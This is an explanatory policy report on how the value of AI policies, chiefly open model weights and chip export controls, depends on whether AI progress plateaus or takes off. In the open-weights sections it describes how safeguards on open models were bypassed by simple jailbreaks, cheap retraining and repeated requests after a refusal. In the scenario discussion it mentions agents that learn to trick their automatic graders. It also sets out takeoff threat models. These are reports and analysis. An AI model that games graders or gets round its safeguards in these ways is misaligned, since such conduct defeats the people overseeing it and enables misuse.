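# AI policies that help if progress stalls and harm if it accelerates, or the reverse

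## Capability trajectories and what it means for a policy's value to change sign

Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed many policies for artificial intelligence (AI), such as export controls on AI chips, permits and subsidies for data centres, licences for developers or for the texts and images they train on, free publication of finished models, and pauses in development. Each proposal depends on a forecast, though its supporters do not always give one. Someone who expects AI to stay roughly as capable as it is now will judge a policy by its effects on prices, competition, jobs and familiar kinds of crime. Someone who expects AI systems to take over the design of their successors, and to leave human researchers far behind within months, will ask whether the same policy helps people keep control of what follows. The two often disagree only about how much the policy matters,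 but sometimes they disagree about whether it does good or harm.

A sign reversal occurs when a policy that is a net benefit under one assumed future is a net harm under another. Open weights are the standard example. A developer who publishes a trained model's parameters (its weights) lets anyone run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it afterwards. If AI levels off, publication gives people cheap access and provides a check on a few large firms. If models soon become able to help with a biological attack, or to speed up the building of still stronger models, the main objection to publication becomes that nobody can recall the weights.

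### Plateau, steady progress and takeoff

In a capability plateau, the abilities of the best AI systems level off for years at or somewhat above where they stood in late 2026. In steady progress, they keep growing at roughly recent rates. In a rapid takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it within months or less.

A feedback loop could produce a takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains it with round numbers. Suppose a coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating the next AI. A better one might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and an AI that could do anything a human can would do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. Using AI to build the next generation of AI is called recursive self-improvement, and it comes in degrees, up to full automation. If the loop works mainly through better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips,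 the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

Progress can stay steady even when AI automates much of the research. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so researchers need ever more effort to maintain their pace. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that once AI has sped up a laboratory, AI's contribution must keep growing to sustain the new rate. However, the "recent rates" in the definition are changing. Cotra discusses an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that capability progress at the developer Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

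Official planners divide the future in much the same way. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has four, because it separates progress that stalls from progress that slows. The British report does not assign probabilities to its trajectories.

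If AI progress stalled now, models would still be much more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Capability is usually measured by time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which a model has a given chance of success, most often 50%. The Government Office for Science quotes figures showing that the best models' time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and is uncertain; *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Drawing on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026)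 reports that the newest models finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

So the floor is models that can finish day-long software tasks, in a qualified sense of "finish". A model still fails about half the tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. METR's older tasks are also self-contained, with answers that a program can check, and a newly hired contractor is a fairer human comparison than an experienced employee who knows the code. Models do worse when success depends on judgement. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff found none good enough. If progress stopped at this level, models could do a day's or a week's programming but would still fall short of people on work that can't be checked automatically.

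In *Advanced AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes what might happen if AI progress plateaus (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, developers run out of high-quality data, and synthetic data proves a costly and poor substitute. They train agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) against automatic graders, but the agents learn to trick the graders. Investors lose patience. Engineers still make models smaller, so capable ones run on phones and laptops, and communities adapt them to their own languages and purposes. Governments stop expecting AI to decide the balance of military power.

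The story then splits on the result of a training run on which a fictional company, FrontierAI, has staked its position. The run uses five times the compute (computing power) of any public model. In the ending called "A Bright Winter", it yields only modest gains, AI stocks collapse, and AI becomes a cheap part of ordinary life while people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later, a rival publishes the weights of a comparable agent, with safeguards against malicious retraining. Outsiders remove the safeguards within weeks, ransomware spreads through shops, logistics networks and town halls, and governments pass laws against publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

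Özcan and colleagues wrote this story in July 2025, and its picture of 2026 is already out of date. Its general-purpose agents lose track of long workflows and wander down "online rabbit holes". In the second ending, trouble starts with a jump to agents that work reliably over longer periods and can find obscure flaws in software. Real systems had moved a long way towards that by late 2026. The story presents this jump as a surprise at the end of a plateau, but those abilities now look closer to the level at which a real plateau would start.

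The two endings also show that a trajectory does not by itself determine what a policy will do. Two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", show this more clearly. Both have the lowest score for capability, but security scores 4 out of 5 in "Slow Burn", where defenders generally keep pace with attackers, and only 2 in "Open Frontier", where openly published models have nearly caught up with proprietary ones and attackers outpace defenders. Any single figure for a policy's value under a plateau is an average over worlds as different as these.

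At the other end of the range is the take-off scenario in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. By mid-2026, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms at the leading American companies, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because experiments compete for a limited stock of chips. During 2027, AI agents drive research at triple the earlier pace. By the summer of 2028, two companies have almost fully automated their research, and by early 2029 one of them has released agents that *The future of AI* calls superintelligent. The step from almost fully automated research to superintelligence takes about half a year, which fits the definition of a rapid takeoff, although it follows about two years of acceleration.

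### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines describe how long AI will take to reach a given level, and takeoff speed describes how fast it will improve after that. AI might match human researchers in 2028 and then need fifteen years to go far beyond them, or match them in 2045 and go far beyond them in six weeks. The difference matters because some policies depend on timelines and others on takeoff speed. A plan that needs a decade to build up an inspectorate fails if timelines are short, while a plan to wait for clear warning signs and then act fails if takeoff is fast, even if it is far off.

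Writers disagree about how long a "slow" or "fast" takeoff lasts. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, count months as fast and years as slow. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that policymakers who hear "slow" will think of a distant event, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The objection is fair, because a smooth takeoff begins to accelerate before AI reaches human level and so may reach any given point sooner than a sharp one without that earlier acceleration.

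Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by its effects outside the computer. In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then make in each calendar year. On a classic fast-takeoff view, AI first improves itself for some months with little effect on the physical world, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On a comparatively slow view, the self-improvement loop needs robots and factories as well as software, and the world becomes unrecognisable over years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of extreme risk expect no takeoff at all, because they expect research to speed up modestly or to keep up a pace it would otherwise have lost.

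Cotra traces a wide range of policy disputes to this one quantity. A six-month lead over a rival country is a commercial advantage if technology moves at its usual speed, but something like a military monopoly if a century's worth of weapons research happens in those six months. Slowing AI down does little good if not much is about to happen, but a great deal if society would otherwise get the technology of 2200 a year after that of 2100. Cotra adds in a footnote that slower takeoff probably goes along with longer timelines to full automation. If so, a forecaster who changes one estimate should usually change the other.

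A plateau lengthens timelines, but progress could still be fast once it resumes. The Government Office for Science warns that a slowdown could leave institutions more exposed to a later breakthrough, such as a new architecture that depends less on scale. Chips that companies had meanwhile bought for other uses could then make matters worse by creating a compute overhang, meaning available compute, not yet used for more capable AI, that lets capabilities jump when developers find a new method or a limit goes away. A law passed in 2027 might therefore be in force during a plateau and then a takeoff, so its later effects need to be considered even if it helps in the early years. This is most pressing for actions that nobody can undo.

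### Sign, size and the break-even probability

Many policies have a larger effect in one future than in another without switching between helpful and harmful. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a clear example, technical research on AI safety. A slow takeoff would bring far more of this research, perhaps hundreds of times the earlier total, because the public would see the danger coming and researchers would know what sort of system they were dealing with. In a fast takeoff little of it gets done, so each extra piece is likely to count for more, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that researchers should focus on the fast case now. A reader of the essay asked whether this depends on how hard the problem is, and a reply conceded a modest adjustment. The same research is still worth something in a slow takeoff, but less, which matters for how to divide a budget.

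Whether a policy's value changes sign depends on what the policy displaces. Suppose a programme brings 10 units of benefit under a plateau and 1 under a takeoff, so it helps in both. If its money and staff would otherwise have produced 3 units of benefit elsewhere, its net value is 7 under a plateau and −2 under a takeoff. This is a mild reversal, because the programme does no damage in a takeoff and its resources merely have better uses. A policy that makes a catastrophe more likely is a different sort of problem, even if its net value is also calculated as −2.

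Where a real reversal exists, simple arithmetic says how likely a takeoff must be before the policy stops being worthwhile. Let the policy gain *a* under a plateau and lose *b* under a takeoff, and let *p* be the probability of takeoff, with a plateau as the only alternative. The expected value is

(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

and it equals zero when *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). This is the break-even probability. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 6 it comes to 2/8, or 25%. Somebody who puts the chance of takeoff at 10% should value the policy at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2, and somebody who puts it at 40% should value it at −1.2. For a policy that reverses the other way, losing *a* under a plateau and gaining *b* under a takeoff, the formula is the same and the advice flips: adopt it above the break-even point.

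People with very different forecasts can agree on a policy if they are on the same side of the threshold, as people at 5% and 20% are when it is 25%. The threshold also depends on the stakes, so people who share a forecast can disagree about the policy if they expect different losses. Raising the loss from 6 to 60 lowers the break-even probability from 25% to about 3%. An argument that seems to be about how fast AI will improve may therefore be about how large the loss would be in the bad case.

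Including steady progress changes the break-even point. If steady progress has a probability of 50% and the policy does neither good nor harm in that case, a plateau and a takeoff share the other 50%. The policy then breaks even when takeoff has a probability of 12.5%, half the earlier figure. If the policy does some good under steady progress, the threshold is higher than 12.5%. An analysis that compares only a plateau and a takeoff can therefore be wrong about whether the policy does more good than harm in expectation.

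The harder problem is that *a* and *b* must be in the same unit, but cheaper software for hospitals and a slightly larger risk of losing control of AI are not. Nobody has measured *p* either, so some analysts would choose by a rule that doesn't use probabilities. The formula still helps people check their reasoning. Anyone who supports a policy with *a* = 2 and *b* = 6 is committed to thinking takeoff is less than 25% likely, and can at least say whether they believe that.

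### When the policy changes the odds

So far we have assumed that the policy doesn't affect which future arrives. Many AI policies do, because they change how much compute researchers can use, who can build on whose methods, or how hard companies race. Even a small effect on which future arrives can outweigh everything else in the sum.

Suppose the policy that gains 2 under a plateau and loses 6 under a takeoff also raises the chance of takeoff by one percentage point, from 10% to 11%. Suppose too that a takeoff is 100 units worse than a plateau before counting the policy's gain or loss in each.

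| | Value if plateau | Value if takeoff | Chance of takeoff | Expected value | Gain over no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | −100 | 10% | −10.00 | – |
| Policy, odds unchanged | 2 | −106 | 10% | −8.80 | 1.20 |
| Policy, odds raised | 2 | −106 | 11% | −9.88 | 0.12 |

Raising the chance of takeoff by one percentage point removes nine tenths of the policy's value. Most of the loss comes from the extra 1% chance of a world 100 units worse, which lowers the expected value by one unit. The rest arises because the policy's gains become less likely and its losses more likely. A policy with this side effect is worth adopting only if the chance of takeoff was below 11.5% to begin with. Without the side effect, the threshold is 25%.

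Not everybody shares the judgement behind the figure of 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think slow takeoffs are better because safety researchers would see what they were working on, society at large would join in, and there would probably be several developers, which would keep the balance of power closer to today's and avoid dependence on a single system. They are unsure whether having several powerful developers is good overall. Others look forward to a takeoff. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' endings, disease and scarcity are largely gone by 2032, but people no longer really govern the world. Somebody who regards that as 100 units *better* than a plateau would count the extra percentage point as a gain and value the policy at 2.12.

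Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give a clear example of a policy that could make a fast takeoff more dangerous but less likely. They consider developing "neuromorphic" AI, which copies the workings of the brain. Such a system would be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal design, which would make it worse to have in a fast takeoff. People concerned with safety had opposed the approach for this reason. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that an opaque system may also be worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Because they think a slow takeoff would be much better, they write that "we should perhaps prefer neuromorphic approaches".

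With the table's numbers, a small change in the chance of takeoff is enough to determine whether a policy is worth adopting. Suppose that favouring brain-like designs loses 6 units in a takeoff and gains nothing under a plateau. At a 10% chance of takeoff, it loses 0.6 units on average. If it also lowers that chance by slightly less than 0.6 percentage points, it breaks even, and if it lowers it by a whole point, it gains 0.46 units, so a policy that helps in neither future can still be worth adopting. Conversely, a policy that gains 2 units in *every* future is a mistake if it makes takeoff three percentage points more likely. A robust intervention, meaning one whose net effect is positive on every trajectory considered, therefore still has to be checked for its effect on the chance of takeoff.

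The neuromorphic argument's logic is stronger than its claim about technology. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not estimate how far opacity would slow self-improvement, and today's leading models are opaque neural networks that their developers already use to speed up research. Evidently, people can improve a system without understanding its insides. The general lesson still holds. It may be reasonable to assume a fast takeoff when doing technical safety work, because early work counts most in that case, but it is a mistake to assume one when choosing a strategy, since the strategy may affect whether the takeoff happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply this lesson to their own colleagues, and warn that too much talk about the power of recursive self-improvement could encourage people to build systems that use it.

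### Testing a claimed reversal

When someone claims that a policy is good on one trajectory and bad on another, the premise that produces the change is often something other than speed. A case against open weights may depend on attackers gaining more from AI than defenders do, and the Government Office for Science's "Open Frontier" combines that imbalance with slow progress. A case against a national AI project may depend on who would run it. A case for export controls, by contrast, may depend on short timelines. To check whether the trajectory is responsible, an analyst can change it, hold the other premises fixed, and see whether the policy's value changes sign.

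Readers may infer that a policy's value changes sign when nobody has argued that it does. Much of the literature assesses policies within the one future each writer expects. If one writer expects a plateau and supports a policy, while another expects a takeoff and opposes it, neither has claimed that its value depends on the trajectory. The supporter might favour it in a takeoff too. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios are easy to misread this way, because open models keep prices low in "A Bright Winter", while terrorists in the take-off story use one to plan an attack with an engineered virus. But the study does not claim that the value of openness changes sign, and in "Decentralised Mayhem" open models do great harm in the plateau scenario as well.

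The last question is whether the policy changes the odds of a takeoff, and how. It is hard to deny that policies on chips and data centres have some effect, since compute is an input to the research that would produce a takeoff, but the direction can be disputed where a restriction pushes a rival to find more efficient methods. A licence on training data would affect the odds less directly, and only if it changed how much developers can spend, what their models can learn, or which companies keep competing.

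## Releasing model weights openly

In 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email, and Nick Bostrom in a paper, that openness in AI research was good for the time being but could later become dangerous. Both expected AI to surpass humans, and both were writing about scientific ideas and source code. The debate has since moved to model weights, where more is at stake because anyone who downloads the weights gets a working system as well as clues about how to build one.

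### What happens after a release

A model's weights are a large file of numbers, and once a developer has published it, deleting the original does nothing to the copies. A developer who keeps the weights private and sells access can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weakness or withdraw the model. Publication removes those options for good, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.)

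Publishing a model's weights also weakens its built-in safeguards. A chatbot declines to help with a crime because its developer adjusted its weights through training. Users who have the weights can reverse this with a short round of further training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of compute for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) published in August 2026.

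Attackers may not need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of the techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and keeps its weights private, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But AISI's testers, who have no such interest, had a similar experience with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. When it refused a hacking task, they repeated the request a few times and it complied.

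Open weights let rivals and researchers adapt, study or build on a model without paying for the original training run, though they usually do not get the training data or the full training method. Some safety research needs access to weights, including part of AISI's work on how models function internally.

Releasing weights also lowers prices, because anyone with suitable chips can run the model and sell access. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue.

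### Sutskever and Bostrom in 2016

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduces the relevant part of Sutskever's email. Sutskever argues that if takeoff is "hard" (rapid) and safe AI takes more work to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help a reckless person with enormous numbers of chips build an unsafe system, which would then take off. He concludes that OpenAI should become less open as it gets closer to building AI.

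The claim that open release does harm if progress is fast is explicit, but it also assumes that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and that someone reckless has a great many chips. There is less support for the claim that open release helps if progress is slow. Sutskever calls sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", which is a benefit to OpenAI and doesn't show whether the public gains.

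*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) concludes that nearly every form of openness is desirable from a near-term perspective. The paper considers whether openness speeds up AI and whether faster AI is desirable. A single laboratory that chooses to share more probably speeds up AI. A general rule forcing everyone to share might not, because firms that cannot profit from their ideas may invest less in finding them. Faster AI looks good in either case, mainly for ordinary economic reasons.

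The long-term analysis is about two problems: getting very advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Openness affects the first mainly by reducing the lead that any developer has over its competitors. Bostrom supposes that a control method needs six more months of work after the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do that work, but one with three months' lead would fall behind a less careful competitor if it did. Similarly, if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use the safe version and stay ahead. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

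Bostrom assesses several kinds of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques looks "unambiguously good", provided it does not give away too much else, and openness about a project's goals is also welcome. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public to prepare, but in some models it makes the race worse. The serious worry is about openness in science and source code. Releasing weights today combines several of these kinds of openness. A developer who does it to help outside safety researchers also unavoidably shows everyone what the model can do and gives competitors something to build on.

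In Bostrom's paper, the case for openness depends mainly on how near advanced AI is, not on how fast it will arrive. If it is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes now will have spread by the final stage of development, so a project could start open and close later. Bostrom sees two difficulties with this plan. A laboratory that keeps the option of closing cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. And if opening later is easier than closing later, starting open gives up valuable flexibility. The second difficulty is severe for weights because a developer cannot take back a model it has already released, even if it keeps the next one private.

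The claim that open weights are good in a plateau and bad in a takeoff follows from Bostrom's reasoning with two extra steps, though neither author says exactly that. First, advanced AI stays far off in a plateau, so the near-term case for openness continues to apply. Second, a few months' lead covers far more capability in a rapid takeoff than it does now, so losing the ability to pause does more harm.

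### What open weights are worth if progress is slow

Businesses already find open models useful, and some of the best evidence for this comes from critics. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee says the models have spread because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance, and finds that American developers offer no competitive open alternative.

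IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from the investigation. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither firm pays the Chinese developers or has a commercial agreement for the models, so spending data are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models.

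The chairs compare this with the spread of cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs accuse Beijing of subsidising models to create dependence, and note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

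This dependence matters less if AI progress stalls, although the chairs do not say so. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does next. If progress has stopped, that copy remains about as good as anything on the market, so a Chinese decision to withhold new models would do little harm. If progress continues, the copy is soon out of date, and the company has to follow its supplier or switch to another. In both cases, the model's behaviour may have hidden flaws, a risk the chairs also raise.

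The chairs want a national effort to produce American models that companies can download and adapt, rather than an end to open release. Their main concern about open weights is who publishes them. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigators also examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones.

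Open models may have benefits beyond cheap software. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that a variety of models may keep everyone from coming to think the same way and may spread power more widely. Models that run on a person's own device also slow the loss of privacy. Almost everyone in this debate has a stake in it. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, acknowledges that academics support open models because their research depends on them, that open models hurt OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations, and that the chipmaker Nvidia gains from having many small customers that train models but can't design their own chips.

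A plateau would now begin with models that can break into computers, so the case for open release is less settled than it might have been if AI had levelled off at the abilities of the 2023 chatbots. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of the model on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes fixes to its code some time before users receive them. For about $1,000 of compute each, GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six recent releases. The House report also describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

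If AI progress stalls, openly releasing the weights of models like those that answer customers' questions at Airbnb probably does more good than harm, but this is not obviously true of the most capable models. Much depends on whether defenders can catch up, which depends on how long they have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in the period, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days from that date to the day being measured.

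The word "significantly" makes this a generous test. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results, recalculates the scores, and counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. The true gap may be wider still. Closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models, and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks that appeared on the forum LessWrong, finds a much longer lag on private benchmarks than on public ones.

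AISI's estimate is specific to hacking. Its testers gave models 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, then matched each open model to the closed ones that performed similarly. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 equalled closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The most recent figure, which covers GLM-5.3, is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a third method, from Lyptus Research, based on how long the tasks take people.

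| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

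It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released during most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag has risen slightly from an earlier average of three months. The House chairs write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from about five months earlier, at building attacks. By Barry's broader measure, the same model is six to seven months behind. The two estimates differ by a month or two, which is a large share of the time available.

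### Whether defenders get time

A lag is useful to defenders only if they have the stronger model first. Anthropic tried to arrange this in the spring of 2026 by withholding Mythos Preview from general release and giving trusted defenders access. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But somebody then has to write a repair for each flaw, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. The Firefox experiment shows that a published repair can reveal to attackers where to look.

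Suppose a bank needs nine months after a new closed model appears to find and fix the weaknesses that such a model can exploit. The bank is exposed for two months if an equally capable open model arrives seven months after the closed one, and for five months if it arrives after four.

In a plateau, the bank is exposed only once. Even with the shorter lag, it catches up for good after five months, while the benefits of cheap models continue for years. Under steady progress, with a comparable jump in hacking ability every six months, the bank is exposed for two of every six months with the longer lag and five of every six with the shorter one. In a takeoff with such a jump every month, it would be exposed constantly with either lag. The length of the lag therefore matters most under steady progress.

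The nine months may also change. AI can find flaws and write repairs faster than people can, so defence will speed up along with attack, but hospitals and town halls still have to test and install the repairs. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about this. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend its own systems during a breach. A critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a large technology company can do more to protect itself in nine months than a hospital can.

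A deliberate delay before release could lengthen the lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is short compared with nine months. A longer delay works only if other developers with similar models also wait, because the first release ends the head start for everybody. After that, a second release with the same abilities adds little danger.

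That is one reason some people regard restriction as futile. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen computer security instead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a similar view and reject non-proliferation as a goal for AI policy. But even if restrictions are bound to fail eventually, a six-month delay may still be worthwhile if governments use the time to make hospitals, banks and utilities more resilient.

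Biological misuse may not fit this picture. Installing a software patch protects against a known flaw, but Bostrom imagines a technology that makes it cheap to create a harmful microorganism and prohibitively expensive to protect the world against it. If open models gave many people the ability to create one, waiting would not help much, and publishing the weights would turn out badly if progress stalled just above the level needed. AISI warns that its hacking results do not apply to other capabilities, so the four-to-seven-month figure is not a measure of biological risk.

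### Released weights in a takeoff

The argument for harm is that a single developer can start a takeoff, and open weights increase the number who could. Bostrom has a model of this, which he calls too simple to be realistic. In his model, building advanced AI requires *k* key ideas. If one researcher finds ideas at rate *r*, the chance of finding any particular one within *y* years is 1 − e^(−*ry*), and for a team of *n* it is 1 − e^(−*nry*). The team's chance of finding all *k* is (1 − e^(−*nry*))^*k*.

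If a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea in the time available, a team of ten has a 63% chance. When five ideas are needed and each side must find them all without outside help, the team succeeds about 10% of the time and the lone researcher about once in 128,000 tries, a ratio of about 13,000 to one. If others have published four of the ideas, the ratio falls to less than seven to one. Bostrom concludes that openness makes a small group *more* likely to gain control of the future if plenty of hardware already exists and a final algorithmic idea sets off the intelligence explosion.

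This is the opposite of what advocates of openness usually expect, and it depends on small groups having enough chips, which they currently lack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Sutskever's unscrupulous builder also needed overwhelming hardware, which suggests a rival company or a state rather than an individual. Weights might still help such a builder more than a published algorithm would, because many copies of a strong enough model can work as research assistants.

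A faster takeoff also makes old weights matter less. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail the best closed models by the same amount of time, so they can handle tasks about half as long. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, closed models would handle tasks about 52 times as long. Anyone relying on the released model would be far behind, although people could still use it to do whatever damage its abilities allowed.

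The lag might also lengthen. The House chairs say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted by training on the outputs of American models. Artzi notes that some people doubt these accusations. But if the chairs are right, followers could not copy a company's best models if it kept them for internal research. Released weights would then do little to start or speed a takeoff at the frontier, and the strongest objection would apply only to the leading developer publishing its own best model.

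In a takeoff, secrecy could leave one or two companies, or the governments that direct them, with systems that nobody else can match or inspect. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk's early argument for OpenAI, that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an AI superpower. One objection is that having many AIs does not guarantee human control over any of them, and that copies of one published model may all share the same flaw. Bostrom thinks the political effects of a tighter race are negative on balance for someone who wants to minimise the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. He finds a tighter race easier to defend for someone who gives priority to people alive now, because it raises the chance that the benefits are widely shared, and even a small share could make a person very well off. Two people who both expect a takeoff can therefore disagree about openness because their values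 differ.

They should agree that open weights make a takeoff harder to halt. A government can order a handful of companies to switch off their models, but it cannot find every copy of a published model, so it would have to control the chips that run the copies. Open weights also limit how long Bostrom's careful developer can spend on safety work. If capable open models are about six months behind and somebody else is ready to build on them, six months of safety work uses up the whole lead.

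It is uncertain whether open weights make a takeoff more likely. They let more people experiment, which should speed research. They also cut prices. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the profit margins of the leading laboratories, whose revenue helps pay for the largest training runs. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, giving innovations away displaces so much private research that growth slows. If that happened at the frontier of AI, open weights would make a takeoff less likely but more dangerous, the same combination that Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw in brain-like designs.

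## Restricting exports of AI chips to China

The United States has tried to restrict China's access to AI chips since October 2022. Its controls cover the most powerful chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, much of the rental of such chips in other countries. Supporters expect the controls to preserve an American lead in AI. Critics expect them to push China into building a chip industry that doesn't depend on the United States. Both could be right, because the lead would come early and a strong Chinese industry would come late. Whether the controls help the United States therefore depends heavily on when AI takes over its own development.

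### How Chinese companies get compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips available to Chinese companies through each route. It measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The total is about 2.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide.

| Route | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
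|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The legal purchases show how hard it is to decide which chips to restrict. The first controls restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but had slower links. The US government banned the H800 a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but plenty of memory bandwidth. That made it poor for training models but very good for running them. Sales continued until April 2025.

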